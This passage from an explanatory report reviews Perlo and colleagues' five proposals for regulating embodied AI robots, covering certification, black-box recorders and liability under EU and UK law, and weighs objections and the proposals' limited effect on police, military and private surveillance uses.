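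### Proposals for embodied AI

Perlo and colleagues want governments to fill these gaps by building on existing laws. They make five proposals:

- fund more research on the safety of embodied AI, including tests of privacy and security
- require robots to pass safety tests before public use, with published details of their training and the places they are meant to operate in
- support industry standards, including a "black box" that records what a robot sensed before an accident
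- decide who is liable when an autonomous robot causes harm
- prepare for lost jobs and other large economic and social effects

Certification could restrict surveillance if it tied a robot to approved places and tasks. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, though it excludes drones. Perlo and colleagues suggest that robots could also broadcast their identity, as US rules require of most drones. A person who noticed a robot outside their house could then report it.

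On liability, they point to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an authorised company, usually the manufacturer, answerable for a car while it drives itself. Liability for a robot is harder to assign to one company, because different companies may supply its body, model and later updates. Barez (2026), one of Perlo's co-authors, warns in *AI robots can go rogue* that until regulators assign liability, competition will push companies to release robots quickly. Barez wants safety systems that work even when the AI model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Like the automatic stops described earlier, these would prevent injuries but not surveillance.

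Perlo and colleagues consider the objection that regulation might be unnecessary because safer robots might sell better, much as Apple uses privacy to sell phones. They reply that competition can also reward companies for cutting corners. The comparison with Apple is also weak because a phone protects its buyer's privacy, while bystanders are not the robot maker's customers. Another objection is that safer language models would make robots safe. Perlo and colleagues agree that safer models would help, but a model that is safe in conversation can still cause harm through the machine it controls. They also accept that the limits of today's hardware give governments some time.

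They acknowledge that a black box, like any log, creates its own privacy risk. A recorder that overwrote everything except the minutes before an accident would expose less. They also call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep some safety data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. But a company could satisfy both by keeping the data for a year.

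The more serious limitation is that the proposals would change little for three of the four users in the table, because Perlo and colleagues concentrate on civilian uses and leave police and armies largely to later work. The fourth user, a private individual, would find it harder to buy an uncertified robot from a shop, but could install a downloaded tracker on a drone they already owned without having to submit it for laboratory testing.
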